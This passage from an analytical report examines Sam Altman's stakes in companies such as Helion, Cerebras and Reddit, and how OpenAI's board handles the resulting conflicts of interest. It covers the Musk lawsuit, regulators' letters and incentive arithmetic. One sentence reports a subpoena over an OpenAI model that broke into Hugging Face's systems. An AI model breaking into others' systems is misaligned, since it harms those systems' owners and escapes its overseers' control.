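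EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition to which Aguilar and Bracy belong, has also written to the SEC. In July, Aguilar and Bracy said the letter urged the regulator to make OpenAI disclose each of its governance risks and what they could cost investors. They argued that the SEC should pause the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI did. They also worried about an SEC proposal to require less disclosure from the most valuable companies going public. The SEC has not publicly answered them either.

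The SEC may already have some of the information the critics want. OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had confidentially filed paperwork for a listing (Fortune, 2026). SEC staff can read the draft and ask for changes, but the public can't see it. OpenAI said at the time that a listing "may be a while", because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026, so the public will have to wait longer to see the filing.

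The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained some promises from OpenAI when they allowed its reorganisation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganisation, notes that the terms require OpenAI to have robust conflict-of-interest policies and an audit committee of independent directors. The board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence, and it has not published the standard it uses. Two directors who joined this year, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Buying ChatGPT for staff is a much weaker tie than owning a third of a supplier, but without the standard, outsiders cannot tell which ties the board thinks compromise independence.

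### Who would bear the loss

The attorneys general say they are protecting retired public employees. They wrote that state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares because of how they invest. Many pension funds put money into index funds, which buy every company on a list in rough proportion to its size. OpenAI is expected to join such lists soon after going public because of its size, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. A Montana teacher could then own a little of OpenAI through her pension even though no one chose the company on its merits.

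"Forced" is a slight exaggeration, since a pension fund's trustees choose to track an index and can usually switch. But switching can be expensive, and few trustees would do it over one company.

None of the known deals on its own comes close to the "enormous financial risk" that the attorneys general described in their letter. If a state has $10 billion of pension money tracking an index that is 1% OpenAI, it owns $100 million of OpenAI. If OpenAI had put $500 million into Helion and lost all of it, the loss would have been about 0.06% of OpenAI's $850 billion value, and the state's share would have been about $59,000. If OpenAI were overpaying by 10% on its $20 billion contract with Cerebras, the state would lose about $235,000.

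The risk could be much larger if a bad deal damaged confidence in the whole company. A scandal might force Altman out, as worries about his candour did for a few days in 2023, or make investors wonder what else the board had missed. A 5% fall in the value of an $850 billion company would be $42.5 billion, or 85 times the proposed investment in Helion. The attorneys general would have a stronger case if they focused on this danger, although it is much harder to estimate.

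Investors can price the risk to some extent by paying less, as they often do when they lack information. But their discount may be badly wrong, and index funds pay whatever price other investors have set. The investors who valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November had seven months to read about Altman's holdings, and the reports evidently did not deter them. They may also have had confidential information that a pension fund buying through an index would never see.

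EyesOnOpenAI is mainly concerned with the OpenAI Foundation's share of any loss. It has pressed Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to revisit his agreement with OpenAI over the reorganisation. In a letter of 6 May, summarised in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), it asked him for an independent valuation of the charity's assets and a review of whether the Foundation's governance guards against conflicts of interest. In late May it wrote to him again about Cerebras. Russell reports that it wanted Bonta to investigate the contract, examine whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, and compel OpenAI to produce documents.

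OpenAI's charitable Foundation and its other shareholders both lose if OpenAI overpays one of Altman's companies, but their interests conflict over how much of OpenAI the Foundation should own. Aguilar and Bracy argue that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation got a fair price in the reorganisation, and that a court could order OpenAI to give it more shares. That would reduce the stakes of the other shareholders, who after a listing would include the pension funds that Knudsen wants to protect.

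It is unclear whether Bonta has acted on the coalition's requests. Aguilar and Bracy wrote that his office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI in response to a public records request. In June the office refused a magazine's similar request, citing laws that protect investigative "and certain other files", according to WIRED's *OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO on the Heels of SpaceX and Anthropic*. The refusal is compatible with an investigation but does not prove one. Neither account identifies Altman's investments as the subject of any investigation.

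### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a promise to keep it a nonprofit. Musk's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) included a separate claim of self-dealing under section 5233 of the California Corporations Code, which covers deals between a charity and its directors.

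Six months later, Musk (2025) omitted that claim from *Second Amended Complaint* but still accused Altman of "rampant self-dealing". His lawyers explained in a footnote that they had removed claims the court had dismissed. The accusation remained part of their account of Altman, but it was no longer a separate claim for a jury to decide.

Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and to remove both Altman and Brockman as officers of the company. He also asked that the two men give the nonprofit their profits from alleged self-dealing and that OpenAI undo its reorganisation. Musk promised to take nothing for himself.

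He was using "self-dealing" broadly. Much of the notice is about people getting rich from OpenAI itself. That fits Brockman, whose stake is worth about $30 billion, better than Altman, who has no direct equity. A victory for Musk would not necessarily have shown whether Altman acted improperly over Reddit or Helion.

The case ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on any of this. After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed Musk's claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jurors had answered only questions about the time limit, as The Decoder (2026) reported from the verdict form.

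Musk called his loss in court a "calendar technicality" and said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The jury did not decide whether they had done so.

Musk also said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. It is unclear from published accounts whether he has filed the appeal. He would probably struggle, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a jury on the facts. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

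The time limit was three years, so the jury must have thought Musk's grievances were at least that old when he sued in 2024. OpenAI signed its contracts with Reddit in May 2024 and with Cerebras in December 2025. The finding that Musk waited too long to complain about OpenAI's change of structure doesn't show whether a complaint over those contracts would be late or would succeed.

The lawsuit helped the critics' case mainly through the evidence it produced. Without the suit, the public would probably not have the court list of Altman's stakes or his sworn account of what he means by recusal.

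### Do the accusers' motives matter?

OpenAI has attacked Musk's motives since well before the trial. In its counterclaims, OpenAI (2025) called his claims "as meritless as they are self-serving". A year later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for anti-competitive behaviour, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Kwon wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried to take control of the nonprofit "for his personal gain".

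Musk does have a great deal to gain. He founded xAI, which competes with OpenAI and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Removing Altman and undoing the reorganisation would have disrupted a rival even if the court had awarded Musk no money.

The officials have interests too. All ten attorneys general are Republicans, as Montana Public Radio's *Briefs* (2026) notes, and Comer supported Musk's work on cutting government spending in 2025. But party loyalty alone does not explain the criticism very well. The Wall Street Journal describes both Musk and Altman as allies of President Trump, and EyesOnOpenAI has criticised OpenAI for doing deals with his administration. Musk's own company, SpaceX, has also faced scrutiny. About a week before the attorneys general wrote, SOC Investment Group, which doubted the reliability of SpaceX's accounts, asked the SEC to examine the company's filings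 carefully.

An accuser's motive is a good reason to check an accusation, especially one that depends on the accuser's word, but not to reject a fact that others can verify. Musk's lawyer showed the court list to embarrass Altman, but Altman confirmed his Helion stake under oath.

A more serious weakness is that the officials have added very little evidence of their own. Comer's letter cites the Wall Street Journal, Reuters or Forbes for every factual claim about Altman, and the attorneys general also cite the Journal. The two letters and the Journal's article all depend on what unnamed people told the Journal about the Helion proposal, so they are not three independent sources.

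The attorneys general also went further than the reporting they relied on, telling the SEC that Altman has "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". Jin and Clark had alleged only the conflicts. None of the critics has publicly shown that OpenAI got a worse deal because of his stakes.

EyesOnOpenAI's complaint about Cerebras has a firmer basis, because the shareholdings appear in Cerebras's own published material. The coalition called them "evidence of self-dealing", relying on section 5233, and its letter refers to that law's procedures "to approve a self-dealing transaction". A self-dealing transaction in that legal sense can be proper if the right people approve it. The shareholdings are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders had a conflict of interest, but they don't show whether the board handled it properly or paid too much.

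Officials who can demand internal records could find out. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June, but those subpoenas were about the safety of ChatGPT's users, as Condon reported for the Associated Press. In August the Alabama Attorney General (2026), who had signed the May letter to the SEC, announced his own subpoena about an OpenAI model that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. That subpoena was also unrelated to Altman's investments.

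## The case that OpenAI handles the conflicts properly

Bret Taylor gave the fullest public version of OpenAI's defence in June 2024, in reply to the Wall Street Journal's investigation of Altman's holdings. He told the paper that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments", as quoted in Quartz. He added that a "fully independent audit committee" reviewed every potential conflict involving directors and officers. Altman declined to comment on the conflicts through a spokesperson.

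Two years later, Altman said under oath that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and had recused himself from transactions where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He said he was "recused" from OpenAI's 2024 agreement with Helion "on both sides", Reuters reported. He was OpenAI's chief executive and Helion's chairman at the time, and he did not sign the agreement.

Altman has invested in hundreds of technology companies. The case for letting OpenAI do business with them is that refusing would rule out possible suppliers of power, chips and data, which its rivals could still use. If the board knows what he owns, and people with no stake in the deal make the decision, OpenAI can choose the best supplier and its shareholders need not care whether Altman owns part of it.

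That only works if the board does what Taylor says it does. Taylor joined the board in November 2023, so when he vouched for it in June 2024, he had about seven months of firsthand knowledge. His statement came before the Cerebras contract, the Stoke Space talks and the proposal to invest in Helion. When the Journal asked about Altman's dealings again in April 2026, it quoted Taylor praising Altman's leadership but nothing from him about the investments. He may have said more than the paper quoted.

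Other directors and investors have also defended Altman rather than the handling of his conflicts. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that its board had unanimously found him and Greg Brockman to be "the right leaders". Business Today reports that major investors still back him, without naming any. An investor could back Altman while thinking that his conflicts are badly managed. Some large investors also share his outside interests. SoftBank and Thrive Capital have both invested in OpenAI and Helion.

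### Did he step aside?

The best evidence that Altman recused himself comes from Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director from 2020 to 2023. She had little reason to help him, since she has worked for Elon Musk and has four children with Musk. According to Local News Matters (2026), she testified that the board knew about Altman's and Brockman's financial interests in Helion when it considered a large energy agreement with the company, and that neither man voted on it. Brockman therefore did not decide in Altman's place, at least on that occasion.

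Zilis still disliked the deal, calling it "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology". Altman had asked the board to explore working with Helion and had vouched for the deal, so the directors were weighing advice from someone who stood to gain from it. That advice may well have mattered more than his vote. Zilis left the board before OpenAI and Helion signed their first agreement in 2024, so she could not say how the new board handled it.

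Altman's descriptions of his recusal don't quite match. He left Helion's board in March 2026 but kept his shares, and wrote at the time that he would "still be recused from negotiations", according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*. Seven weeks later, he defined recusal in court in a way that would leave him free to negotiate. He may just have given a short answer under hostile questioning. But the difference is large in practice, and only OpenAI's written policy could show which version applies.

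The Stoke Space talks, which some directors did not know about, are harder to defend. Altman proposed that OpenAI buy the rocket maker or take a controlling stake in it, according to Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*. The board would presumably have had to approve a purchase of that size, but he might already have discussed a price by then.

OpenAI also depends on Altman to tell it what he owns, because private start-ups rarely publish their shareholder lists. Former directors testified that they removed him over a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). One of them, Helen Toner, has said he did not tell the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Altman blames his dismissal on miscommunication and a breakdown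 in trust.

None of this testimony shows that he hid a stake in a supplier, but it suggests that directors should check his disclosures against other records, such as Hydrazine's accounts. It is not known whether they do.

Critics can also question how independent the directors are. Altman testified that he agreed to return in 2023 only if the old board left and OpenAI appointed a new one that was "stable" and "would work with me". The people overseeing his conflicts therefore joined the board as part of a settlement he helped to shape, although a chief executive dismissed without warning could reasonably ask for such terms.

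That objection has weakened as the board has changed. David Vélez of Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY joined in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Neither had a part in Altman's return, and bankers work under strict rules about lending to their own insiders. Their companies are OpenAI customers, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour Altman's start-ups.

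### Investments that came before the deals

Altman first invested in Cerebras in 2017, as Fahrutdinov notes, about eight years before OpenAI agreed to buy its computing capacity. He had backed Helion for at least seven years before he asked OpenAI's board to look at it. He could hardly have bought those early shares knowing that an OpenAI contract was coming.

This is a good answer to the accusation that Altman used inside knowledge of OpenAI's plans to pick investments, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. If an OpenAI deal raises the value of a stake he holds, he gains just as much whether he bought the stake years ago or recently, and he has the same reason to support the deal.

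Altman also kept investing after OpenAI became important. Jin and Clark reported that he joined a Helion funding round announced in January 2025, when Helion already had its first agreement with OpenAI. The Journal's 2024 investigation, reposted on nhac.vn, describes two other recent investments in companies that hoped to profit from the AI boom. Apex Security planned to sell security software to businesses that use AI, and Exowatt was working on clean energy for data centres. Neither is known to have a deal with OpenAI, but Exowatt's work on energy for data centres makes it an obvious candidate for one.

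So the argument covers Altman's oldest shares but not his later purchases. OpenAI could address such purchases by barring him from buying stakes in likely suppliers, without making him sell anything he already owns.

### Power, chips and data

OpenAI plainly needs what some of these companies sell, and the evidence is strongest where other buyers have made the same choice. Amazon has also signed a contract with Cerebras, and Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Helion's first plant starting in 2028, according to GeekWire. Altman runs neither Amazon nor Microsoft. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, so it is not fully independent, but it has its own engineers and its own reasons to avoid wasting money.

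OpenAI could need more electricity without needing Helion's, though, and no company has yet shown that fusion can produce power commercially. In March 2026 the two companies were discussing a guaranteed share of Helion's output for OpenAI, initially 12.5%, according to an Axios report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (2026). The talks centred on 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035.

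For 12.5% of Helion's output to equal those 5 gigawatts, Helion would have to produce 40 gigawatts in 2030, about as much as forty large nuclear reactors. Its first plant was still under construction, so OpenAI could not sensibly plan its data centres around that supply.

Signing the agreement might still be sensible. If OpenAI can buy the power but doesn't have to, it loses little if the plants aren't built and may gain a lot if they are. If it has to pay in advance or commit to buying the power, the bet is much worse. The published accounts of the agreement don't make clear which terms apply.

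The argument from need is weakest for Stoke, a rocket maker. Altman wanted OpenAI to consider data centres in space, but in February 2026 he called the idea "ridiculous" at a summit in New Delhi, Business Today reports. That surprised some of the people involved in the talks. He may have meant that it was ridiculous for now, and a company can explore an idea that will take decades. But his remark makes it difficult to argue that OpenAI needed Stoke.

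OpenAI's need for what these companies sell is a strong defence of the Cerebras deal and a fair one of a cheap option on Helion's power. It also explains why OpenAI would want Reddit's archive. But this need supports only buying the product. Buying shares in the supplier, as Altman reportedly proposed with Helion, requires a separate justification, since most customers buy electricity without owning part of the company that generates it.

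### Contacts and custom

Defenders can also point out that Altman's investing brings partners to OpenAI. He knows hundreds of founders, and they answer his calls. Altman has said the board wanted him in the Reddit talks because of what he knew.

Altman's contacts are valuable to OpenAI whether or not he owns shares in the companies it deals with. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, a start-up working on connections between brains and computers. Altman helped to set it up and sits on its board, but he holds no equity in it, according to Business Today. He still has duties to both companies and may care a great deal about Merge's success. But OpenAI got the benefit of his involvement without his owning part of Merge, which suggests it could do the same with other companies.

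Older stakes are harder to give up while a start-up is private, but Altman sold his Reddit shares after the company went public.

Overlapping interests are also common in Silicon Valley, where successful founders invest in one another's companies. Fortune (2024) reported, for example, that Taylor launched Sierra, which builds AI chatbots for businesses, in February 2024 and promised to recuse himself from OpenAI matters that overlapped with it. Fidji Simo, who was elected to the board the following month, was then running Instacart, one of Altman's early investments. A board that excluded everyone with such connections would lose many people who understand the business.

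But Silicon Valley custom includes leaving a board as well as recusing oneself from decisions. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, left OpenAI's board in 2023 to avoid the appearance of a conflict with other AI start-ups he was involved in. Altman also left Helion's board, but he kept his shares, which are the main source of the conflict.

Altman's position is also unusual for a founder. Most founders own a large part of the company they run, so a bad contract costs them money even if they have a stake in the supplier. In an interview published in October 2026, Altman called his lack of OpenAI shares a mistake and "trust-destroying" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

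Altman's investments are not scandalous in themselves, because such investments are customary. But listed companies are usually stricter, so custom is a poor guide to what OpenAI should allow once it sells shares to the public.

### One refusal and no finding of wrongdoing

OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion is the clearest sign that Altman's colleagues can say no to him, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of his proposals they accepted. If OpenAI had rejected eight of ten deals he recommended with his own companies, its checks would look strong, but if it had accepted nine, the Helion decision would look like an exception for an unusually expensive request.

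The refusal was also partial, because OpenAI signed the power agreement instead of buying shares. Helion has since cited that contract to prospective investors, according to Business Today, so Altman could still gain from it.

No court or regulator has found that Altman acted improperly over his investments, and he deserves the benefit of the doubt. But no court or regulator is known to have ruled on the question. Musk's case ended because he missed the time limit for suing, and the SEC declined to comment on the letter from the attorneys general. The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review Altman's dismissal, examined more than 30,000 documents and found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary that OpenAI published does not mention his investments, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the firm looked into them.

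### A proper process and a good price

Taylor said in 2024 that the audit committee's reviews were meant "to ensure the best outcomes for OpenAI". His statement combines the claim that OpenAI followed a process with the claim that it got good terms, and each needs separate proof.

Following the conflict-of-interest rules is separate from getting a good price. Suppose Altman discloses his stake in a supplier and leaves the room, and directors with no stake approve a $120 million contract. If another firm would have done the same work for $100 million, OpenAI has followed its process and lost $20 million. If Altman had instead hidden his stake and signed the contract himself for $80 million, he would have broken the rules even though OpenAI saved $20 million.

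The public evidence on actual deals also tends to cover either the process or the terms, but not both. For Helion, Zilis's testimony supports the claim about process, at least under the old board, but the price and obligations in the agreements are largely unknown. Cerebras's prospectus gives the size of the contract and the terms on which OpenAI can buy cheap shares, but it is not known who at OpenAI recused themselves.

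To prove it followed a process, OpenAI would need the conflict policy in force at the time of each deal, Altman's written disclosures, and minutes recording who was told, who left the meeting and who voted. Because Altman's definition of recusal leaves out the early stages, OpenAI would also need emails or calendars showing who opened the talks and who negotiated. The House Oversight Committee's document request might not cover the minutes of the vote Zilis described, because she had left before the new board created the audit committee.

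OpenAI could prove that it got good terms only with the signed contracts, rival suppliers' offers, and the analysis its staff prepared before the decision. For an investment, it would also need a valuation by someone whom neither Altman nor the start-up had chosen. The House committee did not specifically ask for any of these. OpenAI has a fair reason to keep some of them private, because a supplier that knew its rivals' offers could raise its price.

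The conflict policy, by contrast, should contain no prices or technical secrets, so OpenAI could publish it without waiting for a stock-market listing, which Altman has put off on grounds of AI safety (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Outsiders could then see whether the policy, which Taylor says Altman followed, requires him to stay out of negotiations or only out of the final vote.

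## The case that the fault lies in how Altman is paid

On a third view, the problem is that Altman has billions of dollars in other companies and no direct shares in OpenAI, which publishing the conflict policy would not change. Anyone who ran OpenAI on these terms, however honest, would profit when it overpaid one of his start-ups and would lose nothing as a shareholder. OpenAI could change the terms without deciding whether Altman has done anything wrong.

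Altman and Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told staff in September 2024 that investors were concerned about his lack of shares, according to *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

### Why companies pay their chiefs in shares

A chief executive on a fixed salary earns the same whether he spends shareholders' money well or badly, at least until the board notices. Economists call this an agency problem, because the person who makes the decision (the agent) does not bear its cost. Paying him in shares reduces the problem. If he owns 2% of the company and wastes $50 million, he loses $1 million himself. Companies usually hand over the shares in stages over several years, sometimes only if he meets targets, so that he cares about more than the next quarter.

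Start-ups do much the same. Their investors want founders to have "skin in the game", according to a Fortune (2024) article about Altman's pay. Andy Harrison, who runs the venture-capital firm S32, told the magazine, "Typically, you'd be concerned if the CEO didn't have aligned interest."

Giving a chief executive shares in the company does less good if the executive owns a much larger part of a supplier, so listed companies usually restrict outside stakes as well. Altman has no shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI does not restrict his outside stakes.

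Altman's pay can't explain his whole portfolio, though. He was buying into start-ups years before OpenAI existed, and owning OpenAI shares would not have removed those stakes. Greg Brockman has a large stake in OpenAI and still holds shares in start-ups that Altman backed. Altman's lack of OpenAI shares explains only why nothing in his fortune offsets his outside stakes.

### How he came to have no shares

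At first, Altman's lack of OpenAI shares counted in his favour. In March 2023 Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, told the New York Times that many people take work that won't make them richer once they have enough money, "which Sam probably does" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

At a Senate hearing on AI regulation on 16 May 2023, Altman told Senator John Kennedy that he earned enough for health insurance and had "no equity in OpenAI" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2023). Kennedy advised him to get a lawyer.

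The answer was incomplete because Altman has an interest in Y Combinator's investment in OpenAI. He confirmed this in court in May 2026, Bloomberg reported. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged him for leaving it out of his Senate testimony, according to The Mendocino Voice. Mashable's article *Memes on his phone! Sam Altmans trial testimony takes a turn* described the admission as coming "for the first time ever".

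That is wrong, because OpenAI's website had already disclosed the interest, describing it as a "small investment" and Altman's "only interest" in the company, according to *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia*. But the same article reports that Altman once held a second indirect stake, through a fund run by the venture-capital firm Sequoia. He first made it public in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, after he had sold it.

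People whose pension funds own Microsoft shares don't usually say they own part of Microsoft, so Altman's answer to Kennedy is defensible as ordinary speech. But it was a poor answer to a senator asking about his money, and adding the word "direct" would have fixed it.

In October 2026 Altman told Vanity Fair that his Y Combinator interest was a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure", Dina reported. Its size is not public. A blog post, *Y Combinator's Stake in OpenAI (0.6%?)* (2026), puts Y Combinator's holding at perhaps 0.6% of OpenAI, worth about $5 billion if OpenAI is worth $850 billion. If a tenth of that were Altman's, his share would be worth about $510 million, twice the value of his stake in Retro. But it would be only 0.06% of OpenAI, so he would feel little of any loss the company took on a bad contract.

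OpenAI has considered giving Altman a proper stake. In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, then raising money at a valuation of $150 billion, might grant him 7%, worth more than $10 billion. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Altman told staff there were no current plans for a "giant equity stake". Bret Taylor said the board had discussed whether paying Altman in shares would help the company and its mission, but had not discussed figures or decided anything.

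The following May, OpenAI announced a move to a "normal capital structure where everyone has stock", in a letter that *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* (2025) quotes. The reorganisation that October reportedly gave Altman no stock, and OpenAI has not announced a grant to him since. At November 2026's valuation of $1.25 trillion, the same 7% grant would be worth about $87 billion, so the delay has made it more than eight times as expensive.

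Altman told Vanity Fair that refusing the shares was a mistake because most people don't think about the world that way. He also said there was no more "stuff" he wanted. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true", and added that he wanted to do interesting and important work and leave a mark.

People have reason to be suspicious of Altman's lack of shares, though he seems to regard it mainly as a problem of how others see him. They cannot know his motives, so they look at what he stands to gain, and nearly all of his potential financial gain lies outside OpenAI.

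### "Zero percent" and the doubts about the listing

On the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025, Altman made his "zero percent" remark about running a public company. He was more positive about OpenAI being public, saying he was excited "in some ways" but that it could also be "really annoying", according to Fortune (2025).

Most founders have a strong reason to look forward to a listing, because it lets them sell shares that they could hardly sell before. Altman has almost no OpenAI shares to sell, which can be an advantage when there are reasons to wait. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that he told Fortune in September 2026 that OpenAI would not rush to go public. He was not giving up a chance to cash in by saying so. A chief executive with $60 billion of OpenAI stock would have found it harder to delay a listing over safety concerns.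 Investors who want to sell their own shares may be less happy with the delay.

Jin and Clark reported in April that a few shareholders had already begun to question privately whether Altman should lead OpenAI as it goes public. They had suggested Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as a possible successor.

Their sources were anonymous, and the published accounts don't say who the doubters are, how many there are or how much of OpenAI they own. Oninvest wrote that investors "are considering" Taylor, which sounds like a search for a new chief executive, and that is much more than suggesting a name in private. The doubts may also have had little to do with Altman's pay, since Jin and Clark described OpenAI as losing its lead over competitors.

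Shareholders can't dismiss Altman, because the Foundation appoints the board. Taylor, who chairs the board, is in an awkward position because he oversees Altman and might get Altman's job if the board replaced him.

Thrive Capital is one of the large investors who back Altman, and Oninvest describes it as a staunch supporter. But Thrive has also invested in Helion, so its support is a poor guide to what other shareholders think. Two weeks after the Journal's article, Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that the board was pressing harder for returns but was unlikely to fire Altman again.

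### What owning shares would change

Suppose OpenAI overpays a company that Altman partly owns. Call the overpayment T, his share of the other company h, and his share of OpenAI s. He gains h × T as an owner of the company that receives the money and loses s × T as an owner of OpenAI. His net gain is:

(h − s) × T

T is only the amount OpenAI overpays. If OpenAI pays $500 million for something worth $400 million, T is $100 million.

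According to Reuters, Altman's Helion stake was worth $1.7 billion when the company was valued at $5.4 billion, so his share of Helion (h) was about 31%. His share of OpenAI is negligible. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, he would gain $31 million. If he owned 7% of OpenAI, his net gain would still be $24 million.

The same sum comes out very differently for companies in which he has owned less:

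| Company overpaid by $100 million | Share held by Altman and his funds | Net gain with no OpenAI shares | Net gain with 7% of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion | 31% | $31 million | $24 million |
| Reddit (May 2024) | 7.6% | $7.6 million | $0.6 million |
| Cerebras | 0.05% | $50,000 | A loss of about $7 million |

A 7% stake in OpenAI would have left Altman with almost no reason to overpay Reddit and given him a strong reason to bargain hard with Cerebras. It would have done little about Helion, the conflict that worries people most. He would need 31% of OpenAI, more than the Foundation got in the reorganisation, to cancel that conflict entirely.

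The formula assumes that the other company gains every dollar OpenAI loses, but in practice a supplier spends much of what it receives. Suppose OpenAI pays Helion $100 million for work that turns out to be useless, and Helion spends $80 million doing it. Helion's owners gain $20 million, of which Altman's part is $6.2 million. If he has no OpenAI shares, he comes out ahead on a deal that wasted $80 million. Owning 7% of OpenAI would make him bear $7 million of its loss as well, leaving him $0.8 million worse off. Shares therefore discourage wasteful deals more than deals that simply move money to a company he partly owns.

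Owning OpenAI shares would not remove Altman's conflict of interest in a deal that costs OpenAI little but makes the other company look more valuable, as the Reddit agreement apparently did. If a fairly priced contract made Helion more valuable, Altman would gain just as much from his Helion shares whether he owned 7% of OpenAI or none of it, so he would still have a reason to prefer Helion to an equally good supplier.

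The better argument for giving Altman shares is that he would have a strong reason to drop a side project that annoyed OpenAI's customers or drove away its staff, even if he could make some money from it. At a valuation of $850 billion, a 7% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $60 billion, roughly fifteen times Forbes's estimate of his fortune. If his outside interests distracted him enough to lower OpenAI's value by 1%, he would lose $595 million. Helion would have to gain $1.9 billion in value for his stake in it to make up that loss.

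### What each remedy would do

Changing Altman's pay is only one way to change his incentives. OpenAI could also refuse to deal with his companies, replace him as chief executive, or make him sell his outside stakes or put them in a blind trust. The table compares these options, using Helion as the example and an OpenAI valuation of $850 billion.

| Remedy | His share of Helion (h) | His share of OpenAI (s) | His gain if OpenAI overpays Helion by $100 million | Main cost |
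|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 31% | Almost 0 | $31 million | The conflict continues |
| Grant of 7% of OpenAI | 31% | 7% | $24 million | About $60 billion, borne by other shareholders |
| Ban on deals with his companies | 31% | Almost 0 | None, because there is no deal | OpenAI loses possible suppliers |
| Blind trust | 31% until the trustee sells | Almost 0 | $31 million until then | Altman loses control of his investments |
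| Another chief executive | The successor's | The successor's | Depends on the successor | OpenAI loses Altman's experience |
| Sale of his Helion stake | 0 | Almost 0 | None | Altman may have to accept a low price |
| Sale, with the proceeds put into OpenAI shares | 0 | 0.2% | A loss of $200,000 | The same, and his money is tied up in OpenAI |

A 7% grant would be far too expensive as a way to prevent bad deals. OpenAI would have to lose a $500 million investment in Helion about 120 times over to match the cost of the grant. If OpenAI issued new shares for it, the Foundation's 26% stake would shrink to about 24%, costing the charity some $15 billion. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to the tax filing that Slashdot describes. Such a grant could make sense only as a way to motivate Altman or keep him.

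It would also be a far bigger conflict of interest than any of his known deals. Altman sits on the board that would have to approve it, and he would receive all of the money rather than a third. Brockman's experience suggests how people might react. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo asked him at the trial why he had not donated most of his almost $30 billion to the nonprofit, and confronted him with a 2017 journal entry about how to reach $1 billion.

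Altman told Vanity Fair that OpenAI's mission would come before its share price, even if the shares fell a lot. With a 7% stake, he would lose $6 billion if the shares fell 10%. He might still keep his promise, but the original arrangement gave him no such financial reason to break it.

Owning a large part of a company has not always kept founders from doing business with it. Every's *The Case Against Sam Altman* (2023) compares Altman with Adam Neumann, who co-founded the office-rental company WeWork. Neumann had WeWork lease buildings that he owned and sold it the trademark "We" for $5.9 million. A founder who owns a whole building and a fifth of the company renting it still gains 80 cents from every dollar of excess rent.

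A smaller grant would be more sensible. Half a percent of OpenAI would be worth about $4.25 billion, roughly doubling Altman's fortune and making OpenAI about half of it. What he would gain if OpenAI overpaid Helion would barely change, so OpenAI would still need another safeguard against overpaying.

A blanket ban on deals between OpenAI and companies Altman has invested in would be clumsy, because OpenAI would have to turn down a supplier as important as Cerebras over a 0.05% holding that it could ask him to sell. A ban that applied only when he owned more than, say, 1% of the other company would cover Helion but not Cerebras. It still would not have covered Altman's reported request that SoftBank invest in Helion, because none of that money came from OpenAI.

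In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages a person's investments without telling them what it buys or sells. Politicians use such trusts, which work best for listed shares because the trustee can quickly sell them and buy others. Altman would know that his trust had started with about a third of Helion. The trustee would struggle to sell that much of a private company, and Altman would probably hear about any sale. A trust could stop him from choosing new investments in OpenAI's likely suppliers, but outside investors in Hydrazine, such as the University of Michigan, might object that they had hired Altman to manage their money.

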